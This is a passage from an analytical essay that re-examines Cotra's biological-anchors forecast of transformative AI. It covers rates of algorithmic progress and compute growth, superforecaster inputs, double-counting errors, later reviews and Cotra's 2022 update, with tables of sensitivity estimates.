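The growth rate changes the starting point as well as the speed. In 2020 terms, Grok 4's training compute is sixty times larger under threefold annual algorithmic progress than under Cotra's assumption, and this alone brings the date forward by almost two years at the faster rate. The lifetime row is also a problem for the threefold rate, because if algorithms have improved that fast for every kind of task, the largest runs passed the lifetime median in 2024 without producing transformative AI. Either the lifetime anchor is too low for neural networks or the gains measured on language benchmarks overstate progress towards a transformative model.

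### How long the growth can last

The dates above depend on the assumption that growth continues at the same rate until the requirement is met. The assumption matters little for a two-year wait but a great deal for a twelve-year wait.

Reaching the evolution anchor in 2037 would take a final run of about 1.4e33 physical FLOP, with algorithms supplying the rest. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's 2022 estimate of compute prices as 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025. If the price halves every two and a half years, the run would cost about $15 trillion, or roughly half of what the United States now produces in a year. On these assumptions, spending would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP, about $300 billion, around 2033. A run big enough for the genome anchor in 2029 would cost about $10 billion. So the early dates in the 10.7 column are at least affordable,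 but the two latest exceed her ceiling.

Some forecasters expect growth to slow before then. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At that pace, it would take another 20 to 25 years to match the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release. The essay also predicts that natural text will run out around the same time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expects compute growth to start slowing around 2029.

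The last column of the table uses the middle of the essay's range, in which each order of magnitude of growth takes 3.5 times as long after 2028. It assumes that algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* finds that the compute needed to pretrain a model at GPT-3's level has fallen 170-fold, but cautions that this gain might not have happened without the growth in compute. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, the evolution date would be 2042 instead of 2057, and the short-horizon date would stay the same.

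The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to between 64-fold and 1.5-fold progress a year. If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, covering the thirteen orders of magnitude between lifetime and evolution would take under six years at the fastest of these rates and 18 years at the slowest.

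*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 revision of an earlier essay, lists that eight-month figure alongside Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the prices of open models. The three figures are close, but they measure different things and one is a guess, so their agreement is weaker support for the threefold rate than it appears.

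Slower growth can also delay the date by decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left her anchors unchanged, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
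| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but her model caps that progress, so a faster rate mainly means reaching the cap sooner. After that, the date depends on physical compute, which grows about 1.3-fold a year on their estimates and 1.7-fold on hers. Hadshar found that spending was the biggest source of the difference.

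By 2023, companies had spent more on a training run than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to growth in this decade, though they may be better for later decades. The superforecasters also didn't believe the model's results. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when asked directly, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

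Growth could also speed up. Davidson added AI systems that help with research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. A forecaster who includes both effects has to decide whether these systems will arrive before the money runs short.

### Counting the search twice

Algorithmic progress comes from human search. A forecaster who lowers the training compute T every year because algorithms improve has already assumed that somebody is doing the search. Adding all of the search compute S to T therefore double-counts the part of the search that produced those improvements.

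Suppose a transformative model would take 3e34 FLOP with 2020 methods, the median for the medium-horizon network. Suppose also that an automated search using 3e33 FLOP would find a design that needs a thousand times less, or 3e31 FLOP. There are two consistent ways to count this:

- The project runs the search itself, starting from 2020 methods. It needs S + T = 3e33 + 3e31, or about 3e33 FLOP.
- The project waits while researchers improve algorithms threefold a year. After 6.3 years they have found the same thousandfold saving, and the project needs only the final run, 3e31 FLOP.

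Adding the 3e33 FLOP search from the first calculation to the 3e31 FLOP from the second makes the total about 100 times too high. The forecast is then two years too late at 10.7-fold annual growth and 3.6 years too late at 3.6-fold. With a search as large as evolution, the same mistake could delay the forecast date by a decade.

Laboratories do the industry's research each year with the part of their compute that doesn't go into final runs, and they have to keep doing so for the trend to continue. A forecaster can account for this recurring use of compute with a research multiplier, and it gives no reason to add a separate one-time search.

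The opposite mistake is to count the same research twice, which makes the date too early. A forecaster may choose the lifetime anchor because human research can replace evolution's search, and then also divide its 1e28 FLOP by three each year because research keeps improving algorithms. After five years, the estimate falls to 4e25 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. But the anchor already assumes that researchers have a learning algorithm not much worse than a child's, so little of the usual progress remains.

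A similar error comes from mixing two models. Cotra lowers the requirement each year to reflect better algorithms, whereas Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps the requirement fixed and raises the budget, measured in effective FLOP. Either method works, but comparing Cotra's falling requirement with an effective budget counts algorithmic improvements twice.

Cotra guarded against some of this by limiting how much algorithms could improve under each anchor. She allowed the most improvement where the anchor assumed the least human ingenuity. She did not combine these limits with the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, but the last two columns below do.

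| Anchor | Cotra's halving time | Most that algorithms can save, from 2020 | Threefold progress uses this up by | Date, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times | 2024 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times | 2024 | 2029 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times | 2026 | 2032 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times | 2026 | 2034 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times | 2028 | 2038 |
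| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times | 2030 | 2042 |

A forecaster can't use Epoch AI's growth rate and Cotra's limits together for more than a few years. With the limits, the dates for the genome anchor and higher anchors are two to five years later than in the earlier table.

The limits may be too tight. Ho and colleagues found that compute requirements halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That adds up to a nearly 100,000-fold saving in eleven years, as much as Cotra allowed the evolution anchor for the rest of the century. But some of those savings were easy, and researchers can only make them once.

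### The forecast against events

Alexander concludes that algorithmic progress was Cotra's main error. She assumed about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. By the review's numbers, this difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because nobody can directly optimise a model that doesn't exist yet, and because it might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

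Alexander's explanation is that progress looks slow on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and fast on tasks at the frontier. Most of the error came from the choice of task, since the study would have given only about 1.7-fold progress a year even without Cotra's adjustment.

The dates for different anchors are more than a decade apart even at the fast rate, so his claim that the choice of anchors mattered little needs qualifying. He shows that the anchors matter little once averaged, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. He reports that keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

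The compute requirement also matters more in Crox's calculation than Alexander's summary suggests. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. He then estimated that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied a requirement of 2e32 FLOP instead of Davidson's 1e36. Together, the two changes gave late 2028 in his central case, and about 2030 once he allowed for other scenarios. The new growth rates therefore explain about half of the shift. The 2.5% estimate is a judgement, and Crox calls it the more debatable of the two changes.

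Alexander also uses METR's tests to rule out the short-horizon anchor, arguing that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training. A model trained mostly on short feedback that can do hours of work would support the short-horizon anchor. No run has tested the anchor yet, because its median is 1e31 FLOP, about 80 times Grok 4's compute even with threefold algorithmic progress.

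Marius Hobbhahn made a more general criticism in 2022 that has held up well. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price of compute and for algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Much of the missing uncertainty was in g, while she had put most of her effort into R.

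### Cotra's change of mind in 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from her 2020 estimate of 15%) and 60% by 2050. She noted that the increase for 2036 means treating what she had learned as about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by then than if it doesn't.

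One correction affected only the budget. Her 2020 estimate of 1e17 FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's speed instead of a third. At her own rate of growth, this correction brings the date forward by two and a half years.

The changes she ranked highest made T smaller. She lowered the bar to automating AI research and gave significant weight to scaling up language models to about the size of a brain. At her growth rate, moving the model's median from 2052 to 2040 is equivalent to cutting the requirement by about five orders of magnitude. The price correction accounts for one of the five, and the lower bar, shorter horizons and faster research must account for most of the rest.

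Cotra's new probabilities rise by 15 points between 2036 and 2040, then by only 10 points over the next ten years. Several readers found this slowdown too sudden. She replied that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on a training run and would find it hard to keep increasing their spending as quickly. One reader agreed that growth would slow at some point but argued that uncertainty about when should smooth the curve.

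### Changing the weight on evolution

A forecaster who thinks human research replaces most of evolution's search might cut the evolution anchor's 10% weight, perhaps to 3% or even zero.

A rough estimate of the effect treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on Cotra's median with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. It spreads the removed weight across the other rows of her table in proportion to their existing weights. Cotra's own curves have different shapes, so the changes between rows are more reliable than the totals.

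| Weight on evolution | Median requirement | 75th percentile | Median date moves earlier, at 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7e34 FLOP | 4e38 FLOP | – | – |
| 3% | 3e34 FLOP | 4e37 FLOP | 8 months | 5 months |
| 0% | 2e34 FLOP | 2e37 FLOP | 12 months | 6 months |

With the original weights, the median requirement can first be met in 2039 at 3.6-fold growth and in 2031 at 10.7-fold growth. Dropping the evolution anchor changes these dates by a year at most. Using a wider spread of three orders of magnitude, or the slightly different weights and medians in Epoch AI's summary, shifts them by a similar amount.

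The median barely moves because almost all of the evolution anchor's 10% probability lies far above it, whether evolution's search took 1e41 FLOP or the 1e45 given in Alexander's review. The 75th percentile is more sensitive. It falls by about 1.4 orders of magnitude when the anchor's weight is set to zero, which is two and a half years at the slower growth rate.

The result also depends on where the removed weight goes. If all 10% moves to the lifetime anchor, on the view that people will write the learning algorithm themselves, the median requirement falls more than tenfold. The date then comes forward by about two years at 3.6-fold growth or one year at 10.7-fold. If the weight moves to the row for requirements above every anchor, the median doesn't change, but the chance that no amount of compute considered here is enough rises from 10% to 20%.
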